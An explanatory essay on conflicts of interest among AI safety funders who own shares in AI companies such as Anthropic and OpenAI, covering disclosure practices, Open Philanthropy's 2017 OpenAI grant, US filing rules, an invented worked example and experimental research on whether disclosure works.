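# Disclosure, recusal, pledges and divestment: handling conflicts of interest when AI safety funders own shares in AI companies

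## Identifying the conflict: who holds the shares and how they can affect a grant

AI safety funders are donors and foundations that pay for work meant to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). This includes technical research on controlling AI systems, independent tests of new models, policy analysis, journalism and public advocacy. Much of the money comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology, and several of them own shares in the AI companies that their grantees study, criticise or want governments to regulate. Others are married to shareholders or used to work with them.

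An AI safety funder that owns shares in AI companies has a conflict of interest. It can disclose the conflict, keep the affected people out of certain decisions, promise the gains to charity, give the shares to a charity, sell them, or keep them and defend the choice. Before any of that, somebody has to work out who owns which shares and how that could change a grant.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

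Under the usual definition, a person has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest, such as money, a job or a spouse's career, could improperly influence how they carry out a primary duty, or could appear to. The primary duty is to decide something on behalf of others, such as judging a grant application on its merits. The secondary interest need not be shameful. Owning shares is legal and ordinary, and it matters here only because the shareholder also has such a duty.

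A conflict of interest is a risk that a financial interest will affect a decision, so identifying one doesn't require showing that a decision went wrong. The NIH, the US government's main funder of medical research, counts a researcher's financial interest as a conflict once an official reasonably determines that it "could directly and significantly affect" the research. The Buck Institute, a research centre on ageing, says in its policy that a conflict may arise without any improper conduct. Funders can therefore admit to a conflict, and critics can point one out, without claiming that anyone was biased.

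A conflict is actual when the interest exists and bears on the decision, and perceived when outsiders have reason to believe that it does. Calvin University's rules for researchers include both kinds, and Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers any "actual or perceived conflict" between a team member's private interests and official responsibilities. A donor who quietly sold all her AI shares last year has no actual financial conflict but keeps a perceived one until somebody can check the sale, while a donor with a secret stake has an actual conflict that outsiders don't perceive. Perception matters a lot in AI safety because much of what grantees produce, such as an evaluation of a model or an argument for a law, is of little use to people who don't trust the grantee.

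### The funders

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) finds and recommends grants for them. Their fortune supplied most of the $7bn that Coefficient has given away, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, and Coefficient was on track to give $2bn in 2026, much of it for global health. Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a non-voting observer on its board, according to a New York Times report excerpted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, and their spokesman declined to say which one. The critic Kevin Bass (kevinnbass on X, 2026) says it was Good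 Ventures and that the stake grew from $500m to more than $7.7bn in about 16 months.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund asks several evaluators how much they would value each additional dollar to each applicant, then combines their answers. Tallinn put more than $100m into over 100 startups, was an early backer and board member of DeepMind (now part of Google), and led Anthropic's $124m Series A funding round, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. As an investor in Anthropic, he did not want a board seat himself and argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, another large funder.

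Anthropic's seven co-founders and many of its employees are the newest large donors. Forbes estimated in 2026 that each co-founder held a little over 1.8% of the company, worth about $27bn at the listing price before allowing for newly issued shares. The co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares, as KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported. The co-founders also run the business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, sets out a structure in which an entity owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. A co-founder who funds a critic of Anthropic is therefore funding criticism of a company they partly own and help run.

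The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and that stake makes up most of its wealth. It planned to spend at least $1bn in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and one of its main areas is helping society withstand AI's risks.

AI safety is a small field next to these fortunes. Coefficient's technical AI safety team granted more than $140m in 2025, up from $40m in 2024. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, wrote in early 2025 that over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Coefficient, and that many organisations relied on it for about 80% of their budgets. If that share held, the whole field received something like a few hundred million dollars a year. The Next Web cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff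 of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370bn of philanthropic assets. Paying out a tenth of that each year would release $37bn, and 1% of that payout would about match the field's recent annual budget.

Most of that wealth either gained a public market price only recently or still has none. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the day at $97.17, for a market value of about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Nine days later, Nolan (2026) put the value closer to $1 trillion in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Of the 980 million shares on offer, the company sold about 956 million.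 Existing holders sold the other 24 million or so, worth about $2bn, and kept nearly all of their shares.

### Three sources of conflict

A personal financial interest is money that a donor, a staff member or a close relative would gain or lose. Most people think of this conflict first, and conflict policies are usually written around it. If a donor owns AI shares and makes the final decision on grants, a grant that might lower the share price could cost the donor both the grant money and some of the value of those shares.

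An institutional financial interest is money that the foundation itself would gain or lose. When the foundation's shares rise, nobody personally gets richer, but the foundation can make more grants, hire more people and keep more promises. A conscientious employee may be swayed more by this interest than by a personal one, because protecting the endowment looks like part of the job and doesn't feel like greed. Institutional interests also fall outside Coefficient's published wording, because its definition concerns "an individual's private interests" and its policy applies to team members.

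Grantees are also exposed to the value of AI shares. The Next Web points out that if those shares fall, the budget for scrutinising AI companies shrinks just when the case for scrutiny gets stronger. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One gave an AI model's estimate of 10% and said their own guess would have been higher. Bass goes much further and concludes that organisations downstream of Good Ventures cannot be trusted to assess Anthropic at all. His figures, if right, show that many of them would be poorer if Anthropic failed. That is a conflict of interest by the ordinary definition, although the figures do not show that any evaluator softened a finding.

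Conflicts can also come from non-financial ties such as marriage, friendship, past or hoped-for jobs, and shared loyalties. Case Western Reserve University's policy (2026) covers "other personal interests" as well as financial ones because both may bring inappropriate factors into a decision. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and used to run it, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Introducing an interview with him, Wiblin wrote that the marriage made it impossible for Karnofsky to be seen as independent wherever he worked. In a forum comment, Karnofsky apologised for seeming to dismiss the conflict or to suggest that it was not affecting his views.

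Jobs also create ties, though less visible ones than marriage does. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy before going to work on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, a move he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient. Neither move is improper, but a grantmaker who might like to work at a laboratory later has a reason to stay on good terms with it now, even without a job offer. Loyalty to a laboratory can also turn into a grudge, which is a conflict of interest too. Nolan describes prominent safety researchers breaking openly with Anthropic, a company whose early staff came mostly from their own community.

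Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between the two big laboratories. That answer may be fair about personal stakes, but it doesn't address how a fall in Anthropic's share price would affect the money behind Coefficient's grants.

### Where a grant can go missing

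A financial interest can most obviously affect a grant at the approval stage. A donor can reject the proposal, or staff can cut its budget, attach conditions, or delay it until the applicant gives up. Approval at least involves a decision with a date and a name attached, so a colleague can ask for the reasons.

Earlier in the process, a donor's shares can affect grants through people's guesses about what the donor wants. A group that wants a legal cap on the size of AI training runs knows who owns shares in the companies the cap would restrict, so it may not apply, or it may ask for money to study training runs instead of limiting them. Grant investigators guess too, and may be reluctant to spend three months on a proposal they expect the donor to dislike, even if the donor has expressed no view. In late November 2025, Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators, so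 the guesses and friendships of a few people could shape a good part of the field.

Grants that nobody considers are the hardest to see, because one decision about scope can exclude many at once. Todd reported that Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could suffer, and many think tanks outside the United States. Reputation and logistics can account for these choices, and they are not evidence that AI shares played a part, but they show how much a single decision can exclude. Afterwards there is no list of rejected applications to study, and the published grants all look reasonable because they are the ones still in scope.

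### An invented funder

A made-up case with fixed numbers is easier to reason about than real stakes, which are partly secret and change by the hour. A couple own $2bn of shares in an AI company, X. Their private foundation owns another $6bn of X and $4bn of other assets. A policy institute asks the foundation for $10m to research and explain a proposed safety law. The grant would raise the chance that the law passes by one percentage point. If the law passes, X's share price would fall by 20%.

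The expected loss from making the grant is the change in probability, times the fall in price, times the value of the shares:

- For the couple: 0.01 × 0.20 × $2bn = $4m
- For the foundation: 0.01 × 0.20 × $6bn = $12m

| | Couple | Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in X | $2bn | $6bn |
| Loss if the law passes | $400m | $1.2bn |
| Expected loss from making the grant | $4m | $12m |

The foundation's expected loss is larger than the grant. Anyone there who counts the loss of future grants as part of the cost will treat a $10m project as costing $22m, and will want it to do 2.2 times as much good as a $10m project unrelated to X. A foundation with the same values but no shares in X would not require this extra benefit. Two honest funders could therefore judge the same application differently because of what their investment managers bought years earlier.

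The surcharge is arguably legitimate, because the foundation could have spent the $12m on other good things, and a trustee who ignored it would be careless. But applicants, legislators and the public take a funder's decision as a judgement about the project. When the foundation also weighs the effect on its portfolio, the decision is partly about the portfolio, and outsiders cannot tell how much.

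The couple are unlikely to calculate the $4m expected loss, which is only 0.2% of their holding in X. Anthropic's share price fell by 13% between the opening and close of its first day of trading, and a similar fall in X would cost them about $257m. Their interest is more likely to act as a general sympathy: they know the people at X, they have been right about X before, and arguments against regulating it seem a little more sensible than they otherwise would. A safety programme that sets out to change the law could also put much more money at stake than a single grant. If fifty similar grants together raised the law's chances by 50 percentage points, as such a programme would intend, the expected loss would be $200m for the couple and $600m for the foundation.

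The example counts the couple's money and the foundation's money separately because giving shares to the foundation moves the financial interest from one to the other. If the couple gave the foundation their $2bn of shares in X, their $4m would drop to zero and the foundation's $12m would rise to $16m. These figures leave out non-financial ties, such as the couple's acquaintance with people at X. A tie by marriage might matter more than all the sums in the example, but it would not change them.

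### Would a safety law hurt the company or help it?

So far the law has lowered X's price. Many critics of AI safety funding believe that real laws have the opposite effect. Their charge is regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. They argue that large companies can afford to follow expensive safety rules and smaller rivals cannot, so the rules protect whoever is already ahead. Bass makes a sweeping version of the charge, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, makes a narrower one. *AI Safety or Market Control?*, in Open Magazine, reports his view that rules of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI promote risk creating an oligopoly. His complaint has some force because he is an Anthropic investor and would presumably profit from the oligopoly, though he also has other technology companies to think about.

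Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development while Anthropic was winning the race. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, pointed out that the company opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the weaker SB 53.

Karnofsky has written that almost everything he advocates would lower the value of the shares he is exposed to through his wife, if it affected them at all. He added that he did not expect everyone to agree or to be reassured. Anthropic similarly told investors, in passages of its S-1 that Lansing quotes, that the rules it supports could raise its compliance costs, delay its models and "slow our growth relative to competitors". Advocacy may hurt a company even when no law passes. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political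 backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned of investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts because of its public positions. David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Fortune (2026) that investors in these companies should have expected government intervention.

The S-1 is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies list every harm they can think of in the risk section, because investors may sue over one they left out. They wouldn't normally use that section to say that a rule might hurt a rival more.

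In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) gives another argument against the capture story. He argues that experts with no company to protect are just as worried, and that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that the worry is sincere, but it doesn't show how the law would affect the share price. Someone who supports a law for excellent reasons still has a conflict of interest if they own shares that would rise if it passed.

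Whether a law helps or hurts an AI company probably depends on the law. Anthropic (2025) described SB 53 as putting its existing practices into law, with an exemption for smaller companies. A law like that costs Anthropic little and may cost a careless large rival more. This fits the critics' argument, except for the part about startups, which escape the burden. The effect of federal bills can be harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the company's leaked draft would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. A company might gain from replacing many state rules with one federal rule, even a strict one.

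A hard limit on training would probably affect share prices differently from a reporting rule. Tallinn told Semafor that governments should cap the computing power that companies may use to train new models. Karpf mentions that Anthropic was advertising a total market of $30 trillion to investors. Much of a valuation based on such growth would be at risk if the law stopped that growth, even if it stopped every competitor too. This is not certain, because a leading company might still welcome a pause that preserved its lead. Since public trading began on 19 November, outsiders can at least watch how the share price moves when a bill advances or fails.

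Suppose instead that the law in the invented case raises X's price by 20%. The expected losses from the grant become expected gains of $4m for the couple and $12m for the foundation, which is more than the $10m the foundation spends. The danger shifts from leaving a good grant unfunded to funding a mediocre one, renewing it too easily, or overlooking groups that oppose the law, such as small developers who would struggle to comply.

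Where an outsider should look for bias therefore depends on how the law would affect X. A funder biased by its shares would make grants in support of a law that helps X, and these appear on the foundation's website, but it would withhold grants for a law that hurts X, which leaves no grant to find. Funders who are sure that their advocacy costs them money may also be unreliable judges of this, because a shareholder who supports a law has a motive to believe that it will hurt the company.

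Most funders will face a mixture of grants that would raise the value of their shares and grants that would lower it. Suppose the policy institute offers the foundation a choice of two $10m projects, each of which adds one percentage point to the chance of a different law passing. The first law requires safety reports and would raise X's share price by 5%. The second caps training and would lower it by 20%. The foundation would have an expected gain of $3m from the first project and an expected loss of $12m from the second. Its records would list both grants as AI safety, despite the $15m difference.

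## Disclosing the stake: what to publish, and what funders have published

Disclosure means telling other people about a conflict of interest. It is internal if only colleagues are told and public if the funder publishes it. Readers need to know what the policy institute's funder owns to tell whether a grant would make it money or lose it money. Disclosure is the easiest remedy because nobody has to sell shares or withdraw from a decision, but for the same reason it leaves everyone's incentives unchanged.

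### What to publish

The least a funder can publish is that a stake exists. If the invented couple wrote "our founders hold shares in X" on the foundation's website, readers would learn that a law that hurts X would cost the founders money. They could not get anywhere near the $4m and $12m, because the sentence would be just as true of a $20,000 holding as of a $2bn one. Each further fact narrows things down:

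| What the funder publishes | What a reader can work out about the $10m grant |
|---|---|
| The founders own shares in X | The founders lose if the law passes, by an unknown amount |
| The founders and the foundation together own $8bn of X | An expected loss of $16m, with no way to split it |
| The founders own $2bn and the foundation $6bn | Expected losses of $4m and $12m |
| The foundation also has $4bn of other assets | If the law passes, the foundation loses 12% of its wealth |

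Readers still have to guess how much the grant changes the law's chances of passing and how much the law would change the share price. With the guesses used here, every $1bn of shares adds $2m to the expected loss. Someone who thinks the law would help X can reverse the sign.

It matters who owns the shares because readers who suspect self-enrichment need the $4m figure, while those who suspect the foundation of protecting its endowment need the $12m figure.

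A dated share count is more useful than a dollar value. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, valued Daniela Amodei's 241,408,940 shares at $14.2bn at the last private funding round's price, and at $28.5bn if the company listed at the $2 trillion that Wall Street expected. At the actual listing price of $83, they were worth $20bn. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) gave the same figure, and the Associated Press put 80% of the seven stakes at $112bn, which also works out at $20bn each. The Forbes estimate of $27bn, which started from a percentage of the company, was about a third too high. Percentages are unreliable because they depend on which options and convertible notes are counted in the total.

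Relationships can't be included in any of these sums, so a funder has to describe them. The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Disclosure of Affiliations* names the people and organisations concerned, and goes back three years for suppliers. One entry records that the foundation's corporate secretary is married to a partner at the law firm that advises it in Bermuda. An AI safety funder could publish a similar list of staff and trustees who are married to, live with or recently worked for people at AI companies.

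### To whom, when and where

The colleagues who approve a grant need to know about a conflict before they decide, so they can discount an investigator's enthusiasm or ask for a second opinion. Coefficient Giving has its grant investigators keep lists of relationships and financial interests for this purpose. The lists are internal, so a legislator who reads a report that Coefficient paid for cannot see them.

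Grantees need the information as well. If the policy institute doesn't know that its funder owns $6bn of X, it can't tell legislators, and an organisation that tests AI models can't meet its own disclosure standard if it doesn't know what its funder owns. Publishing the stake will lead some applicants to drop proposals that might hurt X. But applicants already guess at what the donor owns, and a funder that publishes the stake can at least add that it welcomes such proposals.

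Disclosures also go out of date. If Bass's figures for Good Ventures are right, a dollar value published at the start of the 16 months they cover would have been too low by a factor of 15 by the end. A share count would have stayed accurate unless somebody bought or sold shares.

A notice beside a grant reaches people when they are thinking about that grant. 80,000 Hours did something similar in its introduction to an interview with Karnofsky, which mentioned his wife's job at Anthropic and said that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. However, a funder can put notices only beside grants it made. Proposals that were rejected or never submitted have no page for one, so only a general statement of holdings covers them.

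A general page is also easier to overlook. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded before Open Philanthropy, explains its approach in *Relationship Disclosures* (2013, last updated May 2025). Its policy is to repeat highly important relationships in many places, such as the page for its top charities, and to list relatively unimportant ones only on the general page. So far it has judged every relationship to be relatively unimportant. One of them concerns Daniela Amodei, who sits on GiveWell's board. The heads of two charities that GiveWell funds serve on the trust that selects some of Anthropic's directors. GiveWell's judgement is reasonable for an organisation that mostly funds global health, but it shows that where a relationship is disclosed depends heavily on who judges its importance.

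### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30m grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, to be paid over three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded with a larger proposal. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

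The announcement included two sentences near the end under the heading "Relationship disclosures". Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Those two sentences showed readers that at least two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors worked for the recipient. This affects how to read the rest of the announcement, because Open Philanthropy had written that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its criteria for a partner, a view based "in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It had also discussed the grant itself with its advisors. Readers still could not tell whether those two had advised on this grant, who had approved it, or whether Karnofsky had recused himself.

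Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people in AI safety, later pointed out that both Amodei siblings became vice-presidents of OpenAI after the grant. One critic knew of no place where Open Philanthropy had reported this. Daniela Amodei also came to own OpenAI equity, so within a few years the disclosure, which had covered an engagement and a shared house, would have needed to include her financial interest.

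### The policy change of August 2017

Five months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the basic case for a grant, and the OpenAI disclosure stayed up. Investigators still had to disclose relevant relationships to the people who approved grants.

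Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives two reasons: the organisation's view of what was important to share had changed, and some disclosures seemed to "unnecessarily infringe on the privacy of our staff and grantees". The organisation could still publish a relationship when this would help others learn from its work and give more effectively.

The first reason went back to at least 2016, when Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that Open Philanthropy would no longer write in detail about every grant. Two blog posts on the case for working on AI risk had taken him more than 70 hours and still gave only an outline. He added that publishing plans could help opponents or expose staff to harassment. He argued that GiveWell needed to explain itself almost completely because it existed to advise the public, whereas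 Open Philanthropy existed to give money well and share what it learned. The two organisations separated in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), two months before the disclosure policy changed.

The argument about effort doesn't carry over well to conflicts of interest. Explaining why AI risk matters took 70 hours, but the OpenAI disclosure was two sentences long. Whether a disclosure would help other donors learn is also an odd test, because a conflict notice is mainly useful for letting outsiders judge the funder. It can be very useful for that even if it teaches other philanthropists nothing.

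Privacy is a better reason. GiveWell's page shows that an employee rented an apartment from a grantee's board member in 2019 and 2020, and who lived with whom in a shared house. A junior employee might reasonably not want a former partner's name on a public website for a decade. But a funder can protect that employee and still publish its chief executive's ties, or describe a relationship without naming the other person.

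On the forum, one critic argued that Open Philanthropy might not publicly mention the conflicts at all if a grant like OpenAI's came up again, and that it might have kept the 2017 disclosure only because people had already talked about it. The policy does allow for that outcome, though Open Philanthropy could also have kept the disclosure because it mattered to the case for the grant. Another commenter thought it unfair to discuss people's relationships without their consent, especially when the grant process had not required publication.

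A defender of the grant found its stated purpose reasonable but admitted they would have been highly suspicious if they had not trusted Karnofsky. The critic replied that nobody can be trusted to judge such an influential and uncertain decision well under a severe conflict of interest. The defender's remark, though meant as support, is quite damaging to the new policy, because people who know Karnofsky may not need a disclosure, but most of those affected by a grant to an AI company have never met him.

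### A spouse's shares

Karnofsky continued to disclose his position. He told forum readers that he regularly opened meetings by mentioning it if he wasn't sure the other person knew, and he wrote on his blog that his wife owned equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023) did not mention the equity at first. When readers raised it, he replied that he had expected people to assume his wife owned a significant amount of Anthropic equity, and he added her equity in both companies to the post. He did not plan to give the exact amount, because he didn't think readers needed it to put his statements in context.

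Karnofsky had a point. Anyone who knows that his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president will already be wary of his views on the company, and may not become ten times warier on hearing $20bn instead of $2bn. The financial information was also at least as much hers as his. But "significant" could mean $5m or $20bn, so readers could not rank his conflict against those of other advisers. One forum commenter asked how much of Anthropic his wife and brother-in-law owned. A moderator issued a warning for sarcasm but accepted that people cared about the issue.

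The amount became public when Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, more than three years after Karnofsky's post. Daniela Amodei's total includes about 264,500 options and stock units held by her spouse, worth at most $22m at the listing price. If a law lowered Anthropic's share price by 20%, her holding would lose about $4bn. A grant that raised such a law's chances by one percentage point would cost her an expected $40m, ten times the figure for the invented couple. She has pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, but the pledge is not legally binding.

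### What US law makes public

A US private foundation must file Form 990-PF, a public tax return that lists its grants, year-end investments and large donors, whose names it cannot withhold. The invented foundation's return should therefore show its $6bn of shares in X.

Foundations file their returns months after the financial year ends. A foundation whose year ends in December has until mid-May to file and can extend that to mid-November, so the public might not learn of shares it received in January 2025 until November 2026. The first returns to list Anthropic's shares at a stock market price will cover 2026, and some foundations will not file them until November 2027.

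Form 13F is a faster route for listed shares. Institutions that manage more than $100m of US-listed shares, including some foundations, generally have to report them on this form within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Anthropic shares held at the end of December 2026 should start to appear by mid-February 2027. If an outside firm makes the investment decisions, the shares may appear under that firm's name, mixed with those of its other clients.

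A company that lists its shares must also publish a table of the stakes held by its directors, senior executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. At Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion, 5% of the whole company is $75bn. Before the listing, Allocations, a firm that provides services to private investors, told its readers to look in this table for Anthropic's real ownership, since the founders' stakes had never been public.

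Lichtenberg calculated that each co-founder owned about 1.4% of Anthropic, far below the threshold. The table shows their stakes because of the jobs they hold or because they planned to sell shares in the listing. A donor with $20bn of Anthropic shares and no position there could have stayed out of the table. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since its founding and is often called a co-founder, is not in it, and his stake remains undisclosed. The $7.7bn that Bass attributes to Good Ventures would be about 0.5% of the company. The invented couple's $2bn would pass 5% only if X were worth less than $40bn.

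### Where shares stay out of sight

Donors can hold shares through a limited liability company, which has no public tax return like a foundation's. Open Philanthropy has operated as such a company since June 2017, according to the announcement quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving — Legal Structure*. There is therefore no public Form 990-PF for Open Philanthropy, which investigates the grants, but Good Ventures, the foundation that makes grants on its advice, discloses them in its own return. A foundation may also own shares through a company or investment fund, and its return may then name the company or fund without listing what it owns.

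Donor-advised funds are more opaque. A donor gives shares to an account at a public charity, which reports only combined totals for all its accounts, so outsiders can't see what any one account holds or which donor suggested a particular grant. Dario Amodei's accounts are a partial exception. Lichtenberg found that they held 4.6 million Anthropic shares, worth about $380m at the listing price. The shares appeared in the ownership table because Amodei had kept the right to vote them.

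Moskovitz and Tuna's spokesman did not name the nonprofit that received their Anthropic shares. How much the public eventually learns depends on what type of charity it is. A private foundation would have to report the shares on its return, while a public charity might never have to name the shares or the donors.

Tallinn's holdings are harder to determine. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reported that his early investment in Anthropic had made him a billionaire. That indicates the rough size of his stake, but not the number of shares or whether he holds them personally, through a company or in some other way. Tallinn once said in a forum discussion that a public list of his philanthropy left out about half of it, so even a full account of his investments would not let a reader check all his grants against them.

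The Survival and Flourishing Fund needs a statement of holdings from each donor whose money it distributes, because a statement about the fund's own assets would leave out Tallinn's shares. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on their giving, so the relevant shares belong to its clients, some of whom may want to stay anonymous. Longview could still say, for each grant, whether the donor owns more than a stated amount of any AI company. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, receives donations and makes grants, and would have to disclose the holdings of its donors and board members as well as its own investments. A list of donors is a good start for any of these funders, but readers can't tell from it what each donor owns.

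### Testing a disclosure for gaps

Suppose the invented foundation publishes this statement: "Our founders have given most of their shares in X to charity, and they do not profit from our grants." This could all be true. The couple own $2bn of X and the foundation owns $6bn, so they may well have given away three-quarters of what they once had. But the statement gives no date or number of shares, "most" doesn't tell readers that the couple still own $2bn, and "charity" could mean the foundation that is about to judge the policy institute's application.

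An outsider can search the foundation's latest Form 990-PF, and any Form 13F if X is publicly traded, for X and for funds that might own it, then compare the total with earlier reports of the family's stake. If a newspaper once reported a stake that would be worth $8bn today and the filings account for $6bn, the couple may still own the other $2bn, or they may have sold it or put it in a donor-advised fund. The gap is a reason to ask them about it, but it doesn't prove concealment.

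The question to the funder should be hard to answer with a half-truth. For example, does anyone who can approve, block or set the scope of grants own shares in an AI company, directly or through a spouse, trust, company or charity, and if so, how many and as of what date? A funder may have good reasons to withhold the exact number, but it can give a range, as long as the range is narrow enough to be useful. If the funder reported only "more than $50m", the top band on the financial disclosure form for senior US officials, a reader could work out only that the couple's expected loss from the grant was at least $100,000, when it is really $4m.

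Relationships are harder to check because no filing lists friendships. Staff biographies, old employment pages and lists of board members will reveal some ties, and archived copies of grant pages from before August 2017 may include disclosures that Open Philanthropy later removed. Outsiders also need to know the dates of each tie, because ties change. Someone who read the OpenAI disclosure in 2017 would have had to check again after Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI, and again after she left to help found Anthropic.

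## Testing whether disclosure works: evidence from experiments and medicine

Even an accurate, up-to-date disclosure helps only if it changes how somebody acts. The person with the conflict may behave better once others know about it, or the people who hear about it may correct for the bias. Researchers have tested both ideas with paid volunteers, and have studied what happened when American drug companies had to publish their payments to doctors.

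### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

Much of the later research responds to an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), in which 147 Carnegie Mellon University students played a guessing game with six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer their guesses were to its value. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

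The jars held $18.16 on average. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version of the game, the estimator saw a note disclosing this conflict in large bold type under the suggestion. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
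|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers suggested about $3.30 more than they privately believed when their conflict was hidden, and about $7.10 more when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew of the conflict moved about $2.50 further away from the advice, which was not enough to offset the $4 increase in the advice itself. Their errors grew and they seem to have earned less, although the difference in pay just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

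Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after a disclosure, though the coin game can't distinguish between them. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel that a listener who has been warned can look after herself, so misleading her seems fairer. The other is strategic. Advisers who expect a listener to discount their advice can inflate it to compensate.

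Listeners discount advice too little because hearing a number moves their own guess towards it, even when they distrust it. Cain and Moore tested this by asking 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, then 281 million. The students first saw a suggested answer of either 422 million or 141 million. Some read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, some that the person wanted them to answer too low, and some that it was random. A fourth group got a vague warning, like those financial firms print, that the source "may have been trying" to influence them. None of the warnings made a significant difference.

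A flaw in the coin experiment is that students tended to undervalue the jars, so the average guess under disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right. The larger errors came from guesses scattered widely above and below the true value. Cain acknowledges that an estimator who sensibly discounted inflated advice could end up further from the truth.

He and his colleagues therefore ran a second study with 261 people and four real houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand $255,000. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) developed this work further. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one direct replication of the 2011 paper, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and counts it as successful. Sah's advisers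 also gave more biased advice after disclosure, but she found little or no effect on the guesses of the people they advised.

The evidence for moral licensing is weaker. An older study found that people gave less to charity after writing about their good qualities. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports that none of three new attempts, the largest with 940 people, reproduced this finding. Advisers may still exaggerate after a disclosure for strategic reasons, so the result with the houses can hold even if moral licensing doesn't explain it.

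*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses other laboratory experiments, in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers could build a reputation or listeners could punish them. Cain and Banker object that the advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, so bad advice was plainly a lie. They also object that in one experiment, any listener who chose to punish a bad adviser was certain to succeed. Real advisers can usually claim, often sincerely, that they believed what they said.

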